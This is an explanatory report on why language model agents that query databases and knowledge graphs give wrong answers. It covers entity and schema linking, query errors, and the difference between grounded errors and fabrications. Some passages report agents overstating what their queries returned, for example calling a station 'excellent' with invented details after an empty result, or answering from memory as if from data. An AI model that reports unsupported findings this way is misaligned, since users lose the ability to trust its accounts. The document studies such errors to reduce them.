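# Sources of factual error in language model agents that query databases and knowledge graphs

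## How an agent answers a question from stored data

A language model agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a database, read the results and call them again before it answers. Companies connect these agents to their business records so that people who cannot write database queries can ask about sales or payments in ordinary English. Because the agent can look up the answer, it has less need to rely on memory, where language models are prone to invent plausible facts. But even after consulting a database that holds the right answer, an agent can confidently state a figure that the database contradicts.

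### Tables, keys and SQL

Most business data sits in relational databases, a design that E. F. Codd proposed at IBM in 1970. A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row describes one thing, such as an order, and each column holds one property of that thing, such as its price. One column usually serves as the primary key, which has a different value in every row and so identifies each one. Another table can refer to a row by storing its primary key value in a column called a foreign key. The schema describes the tables, columns and keys, and how they fit together.

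Here are three small tables from an imaginary supplier.

**customers**

| id | name |
|---|---|
| C1 | Acme Ltd |
| C2 | Acme Inc. |

**orders**

| id | customer | billed | received |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | C1 | 120 | 100 |
| O2 | C1 | 50 | 50 |
| O3 | C2 | 300 | 300 |

**shipments**

| id | order |
|---|---|
| H1 | O1 |
| H2 | O1 |
| H3 | O2 |
| H4 | O3 |

Each table's primary key is `id`. The `customer` column in orders is a foreign key that points to a row in customers, and the `order` column in shipments points to a row in orders. `billed` is the amount on the supplier's invoice, and `received` is the money that has come in. Order O1 went out in two shipments.

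Someone at the supplier now asks: "How much has Acme Ltd paid us?"

SQL is the standard language for getting an answer out of tables like these. An SQL query lists what to return, from which tables and under which conditions, and the database engine works out how to fetch it. A correct query for the Acme question is:

```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.received)
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer = customers.id
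WHERE customers.name = 'Acme Ltd';
```

The `JOIN` line pairs each order with the customer whose id it contains. The `WHERE` line keeps only the pairs in which the customer's name is Acme Ltd, which leaves O1 and O2. `SUM` adds the money received on those two orders, 100 and 50, to give the answer, 150.

Most business questions require a join, which combines rows from two tables. *CoeusBI*, by Lian, Li and colleagues, describes a system that answers data questions at the Chinese technology company Baidu, and in one of Baidu's business lines 90.8% of the reference queries contain a join. *Joins Between Tables*, part of the manual for the widely used database PostgreSQL, gives a simplified description in which the database compares each row of one table with the rows of the other and keeps the pairs that meet the condition. The manual's example joins a table of weather readings to a table of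 cities. Hayward has a weather reading but no row in the cities table, so an ordinary join leaves it out of the result. An outer join keeps the reading and leaves the city's details blank.

### Triples, identifiers and SPARQL

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and every thing and every relation has its own identifier. The best-known public example is Wikidata, which the Wikimedia Foundation hosts and which volunteers and their bots fill. It held more than 123 million entries in October 2026. Wikidata calls things "items" and relations "properties". Item identifiers start with Q, and property identifiers start with P.

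*The structure of Wikidata*, in the Wikidata Query Service tutorial, shows the same data as a table and as a graph. In the table, the first Star Wars film is one row, with columns for its title, director, duration and box office. In the graph, that row becomes four separate triples. One of them is (Q17738, P57, Q38222), which means (Star Wars Episode IV, director, George Lucas). The object of a triple can be another item, as Lucas is here, or a plain value such as 121 minutes.

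Numbers like these are tedious to read, but they are needed because different things can share a name. In Wikidata, Q303, the singer, and Q610926, an album, both have the label "Elvis Presley".

A graph has a schema too, with classes and relations instead of a database's tables and columns. Some graphs also have an ontology, a machine-readable statement of what kinds of things the graph contains and how they may be related. For example, an ontology might specify that only a person can direct a film.

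The usual query language for Wikidata and graphs like it is SPARQL. A SPARQL query is a set of triples with gaps in them, and the engine searches the graph for whatever fills the gaps. This one, a shortened form of a query in the Wikidata Query Service tutorial's *Two or more match patterns*, finds the Star Wars films that George Lucas directed:

```sparql
SELECT ?item WHERE {
  ?item wdt:P179 wd:Q22092344 .
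  ?item wdt:P57  wd:Q38222 .
}
```

The gap to be filled is `?item`. The first pattern requires it to be part of the series (P179) of Star Wars films (Q22092344), and the second requires its director to be Lucas. The query returns the four items that satisfy both patterns.

The supplier's orders could be stored in a graph as triples such as (O1, customer, C1) and (O1, received, 100). A SPARQL query that finds every order whose customer is C1 and adds up the amounts received also returns 150.

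### Five steps from question to answer

An agent seldom receives the whole database. It starts with the question, usually some description of the schema, and a set of tools, which can be very small. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) built the Data Agent Benchmark, a test of agents that work with databases, and gave one of their agents only four tools: one each to list databases, query them, run Python code and return the final answer. An agent's work between the question and the final answer can be divided into five steps.

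The agent has to match the names in the question to records, a step called entity linking. For example, it must match "Acme Ltd" to customer C1, whose stored name is spelled exactly that way, rather than to a second Acme on file. On Wikidata, entity linking turns "George Lucas" into Q38222.

Then the agent chooses columns or relations, which is called schema linking. The question contains the word "paid", but no column has that name, so the agent must work out that it needs `received`. This is easy with three tables but harder in production databases. Lian and colleagues report that one set of Baidu's views (saved queries that behave like tables) averages 219 columns, compared with about 11 per table in BIRD, a common academic test set. Many candidates can also look alike. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, describe an agent that OpenAI built for its own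 staff, who work with 70,000 datasets. One employee complained of spending "tons of time" telling similar tables apart, since some include logged-out users and some don't.

The third step is query construction. Once the agent has the right customer and column, it must combine them with the correct join, filter and calculation. The Acme query takes four lines, but Xu and colleagues show one from their own company that has more than 180. They say it is not easy to know whether such a query joins the right tables.

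The agent then runs the query and reads the result. The database engine does the arithmetic. InfoQ's *AI Changes the Data Interface, Not the Query Engine* describes such an arrangement for disaster-recovery analysis, in which the agent writes the SQL, the DuckDB engine computes the facts and the agent interprets them. This division guards against arithmetic errors, but the agent still has to judge whether the engine added the right numbers. When a query returns no rows, for example, OpenAI's in-house agent looks for a faulty join or filter, changes its approach and tries again.

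Last, the agent writes the answer, such as "Acme Ltd has paid you 150." This step is simple when the result is a single number, but takes more work when the result is a long table or the agent has had to fill in something the user left out. Xu and colleagues describe a user who asks about business growth without mentioning dates. Their agent may ask which period the user means and, if the user doesn't reply, assume the last seven or 30 days. It then states its assumptions next to the answer and links to the query results, so that the user can check them.

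In practice, agents move back and forth between these steps as they explore the data and try different approaches. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the three agents averaged between 13 and 30 tool calls per question, roughly ten of which were database queries. Depending on the agent, between 22% and 51% of the calls were exploratory, meaning the agent looked up a schema or pulled a few sample rows. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 typically wrote one large program that inspected the schema, ran the queries and did the arithmetic, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the same work into many small commands.

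One question in the benchmark asks the agent to find the English-language books in the category "Literature & Fiction" that have a perfect average rating of 5.0. Details of the books are in one database system and the reviews are in another, so the agent cannot answer with a single SQL query. The book's identifier is in a `book_id` column in the first system and a `purchase_id` column in the second, and the values are formatted differently, something like bid_123 and bref_123 for the same book. The benchmark's makers removed the language column and put that information into sentences in a free-text field, to imitate the messy data that six companies building such agents had described to them. The agent therefore has to extract each book's language from the text and match the identifiers before it can average the ratings.

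Each of the five steps can fail in its own way and lead the agent to report a wrong figure from the supplier's tables instead of 150. Any such figure would be a grounded error, which is a false claim by an agent that consulted a source containing the information it needed.

### Data agents at the end of 2026

Large companies use these agents, usually called "data agents", every day. Uber's QueryGPT handles more than 1.2 million queries a month, according to Ma and colleagues, and Baidu's system has thousands of users a day. Snowflake, Databricks and Google sell products that answer plain-language questions about company data. Knowledge graphs are also becoming searchable in plain language. Since October 2025, Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that develops Wikidata, has offered a plain-language search of it through a standard interface for AI systems.

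OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026) introduces the Data agent, released on September 10, 2026 as part of the company's workplace product ChatGPT Work. The agent connects to a firm's databases, including Snowflake, Databricks, Google BigQuery and MongoDB, and can bring in documents from Google Drive and SharePoint. Users can ask questions without writing queries. The agent interprets the data using any definitions of business terms and metrics that the firm has already recorded. It can turn its findings into a dashboard or, with the user's approval, email them. It can access only the tables, rows and columns available to the connected account.

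Early customers such as NTT Data and Thermo Fisher have used the agent to analyse sales and spending and to catch reporting errors. OpenAI says nearly all of its product team and more than two-thirds of its sales-side staff analyse company data with agents in ChatGPT Work.

On the day OpenAI launched its data agent, the technology journalist Kerner (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new data agent skips the one thing* that the company had published no accuracy benchmark for it. Arpan Shah, an OpenAI manager, told Kerner that the company checks that the agent's results are on a par with those of its internal data tools, but he gave no figure. Xu and colleagues describe an accuracy test for the agent's in-house forerunner but report no scores. The test uses a set of questions, each with a hand-written "golden" query. The agent writes its own query for each question, and an automatic grader compares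 the two queries and their results.

Outside tests give a rough idea of how accurate such agents are. On the Data Agent Benchmark, the best of the three agents, GPT-5.5, averaged 57% on a single attempt. It reached only 70% when given five attempts at each question and credit for any one success. These scores can't be applied directly to OpenAI's product, because Ma and colleagues made the benchmark's questions hard on purpose and all three models they tested had successors by the end of the year.

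## What separates a grounded error from a fabrication

Suppose two agents get the Acme question wrong. One queries the orders table, adds up the `billed` column instead of `received`, and reports that Acme Ltd has paid 170. The other runs no query and answers 200, a plausible sum for a small customer. The user sees a wrong number in both cases, but the 170 is a grounded error because the agent calculated it from the database, while the 200 is a fabrication.

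### Three conditions for a grounded error

An agent makes a grounded error when it consults a source that determines an answer to the question the user meant, but makes a false claim that differs from that answer. A fabrication is a false claim that a model produces from what it learned in training, without consulting any data.

Consulting the source means querying it, so an agent that has access to the supplier's database but gives a wrong figure from memory is fabricating.

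Some questions have no single answer in the source. "How much has Acme paid us?" could mean Acme Ltd (150), Acme Inc. (300) or both (450), and the tables don't show which the user meant. If the whole conversation has been about Acme Ltd, the meaning is clear enough and 300 is an error. Otherwise 300 is a defensible answer, though the agent should have mentioned the other Acme. *SpotIt* (2025), a paper on grading machine-written SQL, says a generated query may differ from the human-written reference query because of this kind of ambiguity, a mistake in the reference or a mistake in the generated query. Only a mistake in the generated query is the agent's error.

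The agent also has to assert something. If it asks which Acme the user means, or admits that it couldn't find out, it has failed to answer but has said nothing false. Hedged answers are harder to classify. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) treats "X is likely true" as a different claim from "X is true", one that can be judged false only if it comes with a definite probability, such as 70%.

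Liu, Gangal and colleagues also show why a definition like this needs a stated standard of truth. For example, a model might read a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, reply that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might mark this wrong because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general knowledge might mark it right. Liu, Gangal and colleagues therefore want evaluators to specify the "reference world" that determines what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. For the Acme question, the reference world is the supplier's database, the agent sees whatever its queries return, and the database overrides the model's memory.

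Some evidence suggests that grounded errors and fabrications are separate weaknesses in models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 35 models on extracting facts from documents and on declining to answer questions about things that don't exist. Some models were good at one task and poor at the other. Two that extracted facts about equally well had fabrication rates 46 percentage points apart.

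Whether the data reached the model also matters. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) examines 1,306 replies from a working agent that shows users tables of flights. The model made up a table only when the real one had not been delivered to it.

When the data is available, the typical mistake may be a real value in the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines 53 unsupported numbers in papers written by AI research agents. Of these, 47 existed in the agent's own files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and only six could not be found. The two kinds of error are not always easy to distinguish. When one annotator relabelled 20 claims blind, a quarter of the labels changed, but all the changes were towards misplaced values.

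### Where the chain breaks

The agent turns the question into a query and the query's result into an answer, and a grounded error can arise at either step. In a question-query mismatch, the query runs but retrieves something other than what the user asked for. This happens when entity linking, schema linking or query construction goes wrong. In a result-answer mismatch, the agent's final answer does not match what the query returned. The table shows the four combinations for the question about Acme Ltd.

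| Query matches question? | Answer matches result? | What the agent does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Sums `received`, gets 150, reports 150 | Correct |
| No | Yes | Sums `billed`, gets 170, reports 170 | Question-query mismatch |
| Yes | No | Sums `received`, gets 150, reports "150 on each order" | Result-answer mismatch |
| No | No | Sums `billed`, gets 170, reports "170 on each order" | Both mismatches |

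Recent taxonomies of agent errors make similar divisions. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts hallucinations into 14 subcategories, including "Query Misalign", an inaccurate retrieval query, and "Summarize Misalign", a misleading summary of what the agent retrieved. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which covers legal agents, distinguishes a "Tool-Call Error", the wrong tool or arguments, from "Observation Misuse", a misreading of a tool's output. It records mistakes about the law separately from mistakes in the agent's procedure, because one step can contain either or both.

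AgentHallu also offers a test for finding the step that caused a wrong answer. The test replaces one step with a correct version and lets the agent continue from there. The earliest step whose correction makes the final answer right is the one responsible. In the 170 case, changing `billed` to `received` produces 150, so the error was in the query. The test is difficult to apply to real runs. Human annotators initially agreed 98.9% of the time on whether an answer was hallucinated, but only 77.9% of the time on which step caused it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 13 models in the study, found the right step in 41.1% of cases.

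An answer can also be false because the stored data is wrong, even when the query is correct and the agent reports the result accurately. Suppose Acme Ltd paid 110 on order O1 but a clerk typed 100. A correct query for Acme's total returns 150 and the agent reports 150, but the true total is 160. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024) makes the general point that text can be grounded in its data and still be factually incorrect. The agent asserted exactly what the source determines, so this is a data error rather than a grounded error, and someone has to correct the record.

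### Hard cases

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a factory case in which an agent queried a database for a bonding station using a made-up identifier, BOND-1, got no rows back, and reported that quality there was excellent. The false claim meets all three conditions for a grounded error because the database held the station's real defect records. It resembles a fabrication because the identifier came from the model's training, but the agent used that identifier in the query, which makes it a question-query mismatch. There was also a result-answer mismatch, since an empty result couldn't support the word "excellent".

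A figure that the model supplies from memory after a query returns nothing is harder to classify. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on commercial data services that return an empty result when they don't recognise a search term. After one such result, a model answered from memory that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies". If the service held that count under another label, this was a grounded error in which the agent went wrong twice, by querying the wrong label and by giving an answer that the query had not returned. If the service had no such count, a false figure would be a fabrication, even though the agent had queried the service first, because the source held no right answer for it to contradict.

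The remembered figure may also be right. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested products that answer questions from a collection of documents, including one sold by their own company. They confirmed that the answers to 18 questions were missing from the collection, then asked each question three times. Google's system answered in 53 of the 54 trials instead of declining, and 33 of its answers were correct. Do Rosario and colleagues call even the correct answers "grounding violations", because the system answered without support from its documents. The correct answers contain no factual error, so they are not grounded errors, but a user could easily be misled about where they came from.

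Preferring the data to memory can also make answers worse. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes runs in which a tool returned nothing and the model replaced a correct answer from memory with "insufficient information".

A wrong query can produce a correct answer. If an agent is asked how much Acme Inc. has paid and sums `billed`, it will correctly answer 300, because Acme Inc. has paid its one invoice in full. The claim is true, so there is no grounded error, but there is still a question-query mismatch. The same query will give a false answer if Acme Inc. leaves an invoice partly unpaid.

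Ordinary tests miss this because they compare the results of the generated query and the reference query on only one database. In one of *SpotIt*'s examples, both queries return 2 on the test database. The paper's method instead searches for another database on which their results differ.

In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) measure a related kind of luck. They plant a fault in a data system, show an agent the wrong figure that results, and ask it to name the cause. A correct diagnosis counts as a "lucky guess" if the agent inspected less than half the evidence along a known path to the fault. Seven models named the right cause 48% of the time on average, and about 18% of a typical model's correct answers were lucky guesses. The grader accepts only one path per fault, so it may mark down some sound investigations that took another route.

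When data is stale, the type of error depends on which sources the agent can query. In one of Kwok and colleagues' cases, a date error makes a payments system use the previous day's exchange rates. The company's dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, and nothing raises an error. An agent that can see only the dashboard and reports $124 million is passing on a data error. If it can also query the payments and the correct rates, it could calculate the right total, so reporting $124 million is a grounded error. The wording also matters, because "Acme Ltd had paid 150 as of last night's update" is true even if more money arrived this morning.

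### The dispute over "hallucination"

Many researchers call these errors "hallucinations", a word whose meaning has shifted. Liu, Gangal and colleagues trace it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. In research on summarization, it meant any detail the source did not support, even a true one. Later it covered fluent falsehoods in general, and then the actions of agents.

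Much of the current disagreement is about which of three conditions a wrong answer must meet to count as a hallucination: that the answer is false, that the model made something up, and that the fault lies with the model rather than its input.

Liu, Yang and colleagues apply the label to any plausible answer that differs from the known correct one, and they even have a category for mistakes that the user introduced. This definition is easy to apply wherever there is an answer key. But it gives Acme's 170 and 200 the same label, although fixing one requires a better query and fixing the other requires running a query at all.

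*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses "hallucinations" to mean "fictitious or erroneous operations" that stem from overconfidence. It sorts them by the stage at which they arise: reasoning, execution, perception, memory or communication between agents. A tool call with incorrect, omitted or fabricated parameters is a hallucination of execution. On this view, an agent that sends the wrong query has already made an error before it tells the user anything, which is a useful correction to definitions that look only at the final text. The survey is less clear about fault. It calls agent hallucinations "endogenous", meaning that they arise within the agent, but it also lists incomplete or inaccurate tool documentation among their causes, and that misleads the agent from outside.

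Chethan emphasizes invention and separates "tool-parameter fabrication" from factual hallucination, arguing that people can check an invented fact, whereas an invented parameter silently fetches the wrong data. A possible remedy is to restrict the agent to identifiers that exist. But the category leaves out errors that involve only real identifiers. For example, `billed` is a real column, so a list of valid names would not stop an agent from choosing it by mistake.

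In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) count a wider range of errors as fabrication. They write that a model querying a database fabricates "structural references", which include column names, joins, filter values and the logic of a calculation. The term "structural references" usefully distinguishes these errors from invented facts. "Fabricates" fits a column that doesn't exist, but not some of their own examples. A model asked about "sales", for instance, may use a real sales table that is not the one the company means. It would be more accurate to say that the model guessed wrong, since by their account the schema doesn't record what business terms mean and the model has to infer it.

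Calling an error a "reasoning error" instead of a "hallucination" can make a system sound more reliable. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) estimates that its method for writing database queries removes 98.7% of observable "schema hallucinations". Another 174 queries ran without an error but returned the wrong result. The paper classes those as reasoning errors, so they don't count against the 98.7%. A manager who heard only that figure could expect far more reliable answers than the system gives.

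Li and colleagues write of the failures they study, "This is not hallucination and it is not a model capability problem." Their example is an agent that searches for "vice_president" in a service that accepts only "vp". The agent's term was reasonable, the published schema did not rule it out, and the service returned an empty result with a success code when it should have returned an error. They conclude that the model did nothing wrong and that the interface was misleading. Their account of the query is persuasive, especially since all twelve models they tested failed on one such field but almost never failed once the schema listed its accepted values.

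The argument is weaker for what the agent tells the user. An agent that receives no rows and reports that these companies have no vice presidents claims more than the result shows. Li and colleagues themselves warn developers that an empty result from a filtered query "is not evidence of absence". The figure of 5 to 7 million engineers came from the model, not the interface.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues formally define a hallucination as an output that contains at least one claim that is false in the reference world. The definition doesn't consider fault, so the missing vice presidents would count, whoever caused the mistake. Yet Liu and colleagues also write that "we do not call every wrong answer a hallucination", and want to exclude cases in which an agent understands its situation but plans badly. This exclusion works for actions, because an agent that tries to click a button that isn't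 on the page has a false belief, while one that clicks the wrong button on the page may only have a bad plan. It is harder to apply to answers from a database, because a badly planned query still ends in a false statement such as "Acme Ltd has paid 170".

These definitions also point to different repairs. Li and colleagues want the owners of data services to publish the values their services accept, while Rumiantsau and Fokeev want companies to write down what their business terms mean. Either repair can be made without agreeing on a name for the error, and the term "grounded error" leaves open what is at fault.

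## Matching names to records

Before an agent can add up Acme Ltd's payments, it has to find Acme Ltd in the data. This step is called entity linking. It produces an identifier in a knowledge graph, such as Q38222 for George Lucas, and usually a column value that the agent can filter on in a database. Researchers often call the database version value linking. In *Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings* (2026), a benchmark on table data, value linking covers exact matches and values that differ from the question by a synonym, an abbreviation, a typo or a date format.

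A stored value may look nothing like the words in the question. *DIVER* (Nan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a schools database that records a "state special school" as "SSS". An agent that filters on the full phrase gets no rows. Similarly, a commercial data service may accept only "vp" for a vice president. *SERL-SQL* (2026) describes a model that got an empty result after failing to translate the question into the database's codes and mishandling the dates.

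Hou, Zhang and Meng (2025), in *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking*, note that one thing can have several names, such as "IBM" and "International Business Machines", and that one name can refer to several things, such as Apple the company and the fruit. The surrounding words usually show which thing is meant, but a short question may not contain enough of them. *Leveraging the Power of Large Language Models in Entity Linking* (2025) gives the example of "Ireland" in a brief snippet, and adds that a country and its national team can share a name. Other names require background knowledge, such as knowing that "the Big Apple" means New York City.

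### How an agent finds the record

The quickest way to match a name to a record is for the model to write the identifier from memory, which works best for famous things. Ranaldi, Zugarini and colleagues (2025), in *Protoknowledge Shapes Behaviour of LLMs in Downstream Tasks*, tested models on 200 of the most heavily used items in Wikidata. GPT-4 gave the right identifier for 74% of the 39 most popular items and 48% of the rest. A random sample of 1,000 items was much harder, and Llama-3-70B got only 24 right, all in the more popular half. Newer models may remember more, but few of Wikidata's 123 million entries are as well known as the 200 in the first test.

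An agent can also explore the graph before it writes the final query. In *GRASP* (Walter and Bast, 2025), a language model runs trial queries and searches for identifiers and stored values that fit the question. This approach equalled or beat the best earlier results on several Wikidata benchmarks without any training for the task.

A search can also miss a record because the index omits it. Alekseev, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *The benefits of query-based KGQA systems for complex and temporal questions*, built a search index of Wikidata that leaves out every item with fewer than ten properties. This kept the index to 15 million entries, but an agent that relies on it cannot find the omitted items.

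In a database, the agent searches the columns. Nan and colleagues give their system four tools for this. One checks whether a column contains an exact value, another returns the five most similar values, a third lists up to 20 distinct values, and a fourth fetches the column's description. A similarity search for "state special school" may miss "SSS" because the abbreviation doesn't resemble the full phrase. The agent can find it by listing the column's values and reading its description.

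On the BIRD test set, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32% to 43% when Nan and colleagues' system used this kind of probing to give it hints from the database. The hints also covered columns and formulas, so the gain can't all be attributed to better linking. On Spider, an older test set with smaller databases and clearer questions, the hints slightly lowered the scores of several systems.

A search often returns several candidate records, and the model has to choose between them. Hou and colleagues show it up to ten, each with a short description, and have it answer with a candidate's number, or zero if none fits. Without the zero option, the model would have to pick a wrong record whenever the search had missed the right one. Their system then puts the chosen entities back into the sentence, asks the model whether they make sense together, and allows one revision. It averaged an F1 score of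 0.825 on ten test sets (F1 combines the share of the system's links that are correct with the share of all correct links that it finds). Older specialised systems did better on some sets.

Models use context when they have it. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) examined Llama-2 7B's internal representations of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state as the model processed texts about them. The representations were mixed together in the first layer and clearly separate by layer 8. But a question such as "How much has Acme paid us?" provides very little context.

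### The wrong Acme

Suppose the user asks how much Acme Ltd has paid, and the agent searches the customer names for "Acme". It gets two rows and picks C2, which is Acme Inc. It then chooses the right column, joins the tables correctly and adds up the money received, but it reports that Acme Ltd has paid 300 when the right answer is 150. The result looks normal because 300 is the amount another customer actually paid.

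The table shows how different linking errors change the answer to the same question. In the last row's hypothetical case, a clerk opened a second account for Acme Ltd under the name "ACME Limited" and booked order O2 to it.

| What happens | Filter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct link | `name = 'Acme Ltd'` | 150 |
| Invented identifier | `id = 'ACME-LTD'` | nothing |
| Wrong namesake | `name = 'Acme Inc.'` | 300 |
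| Broader group than the user meant | `name LIKE 'Acme%'` | 450 |
| Two names for one customer, never joined | `name = 'Acme Ltd'` | 100 |

Careful spelling would distinguish the two Acmes, but not two people with the same name. *JEL* (2025), a paper on linking names in the news to a knowledge graph, describes two men called David Davis. An older system that compared only the spelling gave them a perfect similarity score of 1.0. A newer model also compared the text around the name with the description in the graph and correctly rejected the match.

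An agent can also choose a record that is related to what the user meant but is broader or narrower. Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026), in *Think Before You Link*, asked a model to match names in texts to Wikipedia articles. For a Hindi phrase meaning "Islamic tradition", the right article, *Islamic culture*, came second in the search results, but the model chose *Islamic family law*. In an Indonesian text, "Kinabalu" meant a federal constituency, which came ninth in the results. The model chose the first result, the city of Kota Kinabalu.

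In a database, the wrong kind of filter can cause the same error. Nan and colleagues note that a system which retrieves one similar value may filter for exactly that value when a pattern is needed. If the user wants the total for both Acmes, an exact filter on "Acme Ltd" gives 150 instead of 450. The pattern `LIKE 'Acme%'` would find both, but it is wrong for a question about Acme Ltd alone.

When one thing has several names, a search for any of them may succeed. Chethan describes a soldering-line temperature sensor that process engineers call TT-4201. It is labeled %IW64 in the machine's control program and ReflowZone4 in the production system. An agent asked whether the station is running within its limits treats these as three separate measurements. Two agents can also disagree because one writes "S1" and the other "North Machining Area" for the same place.

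An agent is at fault for missing a duplicate account only if the database connects the two accounts. If the supplier's database has a table of duplicate accounts, an agent that overlooks "ACME Limited" has made a grounded error. If nothing in the database connects the accounts, the agent could not have known they were duplicates, and the supplier has to correct its records.

### The station that did not exist

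Chethan found the bonding-station error while building an analysis system for a simulated factory. The agent ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and had twelve analysis tools, which accepted any text as an identifier. When asked for "non-conformance trends" (patterns in defect reports) at the bonding station, the agent used the filter `station_id = 'BOND-1'`, but the station's identifier was S4 because it was the fourth of six on the line.

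The station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week, but the agent took the empty result to mean there had been no failures and called the station excellent.

The answer cited problems with the adhesive's curing temperature, referred to an aerospace quality standard and included a chart of failure types. These details were convincing, but none of them can have come from the query, which had returned nothing. They also fit poorly with a conclusion that nothing was wrong.

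Chethan then tested how often the model invented identifiers, using 12 everyday questions for each of six simulated operations, from aerospace and drug manufacturing to warehousing. The 72 questions used ordinary phrases such as "the bonding station" and left the model to supply the identifier. When the tools accepted free text, the model invented 31 of the 72 identifiers (43%). Invented names such as TABLET-PRESS-1 in the drug factory and REFLOW-OVEN in the electronics plant sounded right for the industry. The rate ranged from 33% in the warehouse to 50% in the drug and food factories.

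Next, Chethan restricted the tools to identifiers from an ontology, here a configuration file that lists each site's stations, products and failure codes. The model invented no identifiers, and all 72 calls returned correct results. If an agent tried BOND-1, the software would reject the call and return the valid options, S1 to S6, so that the agent could try again.

Any software that blocks every unlisted identifier would produce the same 0%. Chethan acknowledges that a plain list of allowed values, without the rest of the ontology, would probably have removed most of the inventions. The experiment compared the full system only with no guidance, and did not test milder remedies such as showing the model a few valid examples or letting it search documents.

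The 43% figure comes from one model, and Chethan warns against applying it to others. The same team wrote all six simulations. Five had six stations each and the food factory had 14, while a real plant can have thousands of pieces of equipment. Chethan works for Siemens Digital Industries Software and did the research as part of that job.

The counts are also hard to reconcile. The results table lists 31 invented identifiers, 27 empty results and 14 correct results as separate groups, totaling 72. But Chethan also writes that 27 of the 31 invented identifiers returned nothing and the other four caused SQL errors, and that the model produced an identifier matching the schema in only 14 calls. On that reading, 81% of the calls lacked a valid identifier.

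Models may choose terms less accurately from a larger ontology. Chethan expects them to do just as well with longer lists, but the experiment didn't test this. Li, Dhal and colleagues (2026), in *MetaHarmonizer*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 match descriptions from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to the standard terms of a biomedical ontology. From memory, it got 54.9% right and invented terms at a rate of 34.5%. When it was given all 17,638 valid terms, that rate fell to 6.0%, but accuracy rose only to 63.7%. The model had apparently replaced many of the invented terms with real but wrong ones. For an agent that queries a database, this could be worse, because an invented name usually returns nothing, while a real but wrong one returns the wrong data.

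### Wikidata numbers in an imaginary graph

Qwen3-32B had to guess the station's identifier because it had never seen the factory's records. But a model may have seen a well-known graph's identifiers so often that it writes them where they don't belong.

In *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025) tested this on 11 open models. They asked each model to write SPARQL queries to answer questions such as "Who developed Skype?", in three versions of the task. In the first, the model got only the question and the name of the graph, Wikidata. In the second, it also got the identifiers it needed, which for this question were Q40984 for Skype and P178 for "developer". In the third, the researchers removed every mention of Wikidata and replaced its identifiers with random numbers from an imaginary graph, so Skype became 6211 and "developer" became 1548.

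The models often used Wikidata's identifiers for the imaginary graph anyway. On QALD-9-plus, a popular set of test questions, eight of the 11 models did this at rates of 27% to 32%. One query about Jupiter's moons contained P2067, Wikidata's property for mass, which means nothing in a graph with its own numbering.

The scores also show how much the models relied on memory. Mistral-Large, the best of them on these questions, wrote a correct query 6% of the time when given only the question. Its score rose to 61% with the Wikidata identifiers, but only to 46% with made-up ones. The made-up identifiers came with the same labels, so some of the 61% probably came from familiarity with Wikidata. The difference was smaller for Qwen 2.5 72B, which scored 56% with the Wikidata identifiers and 50% with the made-up ones.

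On MCWQ, a rarely used question set, the best score was 15% with the real identifiers and 1% with the made-up ones. Gashkov and colleagues attribute the gap between the two question sets to memorisation. Difficulty could explain part of it, since the MCWQ questions often combine more conditions. The researchers rewrote 140 of them in better English, which made little difference, but the rewritten questions kept the same conditions. They tested no commercial models, and none of the models they tested could search the graph.

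Wikidata identifiers are arbitrary, so a model can learn that 38222 stands for George Lucas only by seeing the name and number together. This happens often for famous items on a public website, which is why memory would help on Wikidata and fail elsewhere. When Ranaldi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the right Wikidata identifiers for each question without saying what they stood for, its F1 score on query writing fell only from 63 to 58, so it evidently recognised many of the numbers. With no identifiers at all, its score fell to 25.

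Some public identifiers in medicine are much less familiar. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025), GPT-4o recalled the right identifier for 17.8% of the Gene Ontology's terms for parts of cells, but only 8.8% of the terms in a catalogue of disease symptoms and signs. Llama 3.1 did about as badly. The cell terms averaged 209 links to proteins in biomedical databases, and the symptom terms averaged 14 links to diseases, so the models had probably seen the cell terms' identifiers far more often.

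Extra training doesn't easily fix this. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) trained models on pairs of terms and identifiers. The models could work out new pairs when matching gene symbols to protein names, but they could only memorize pairs whose identifiers were arbitrary numbers. The later journal version concludes that training is unlikely to solve the problem and that looking identifiers up is becoming the usual remedy.

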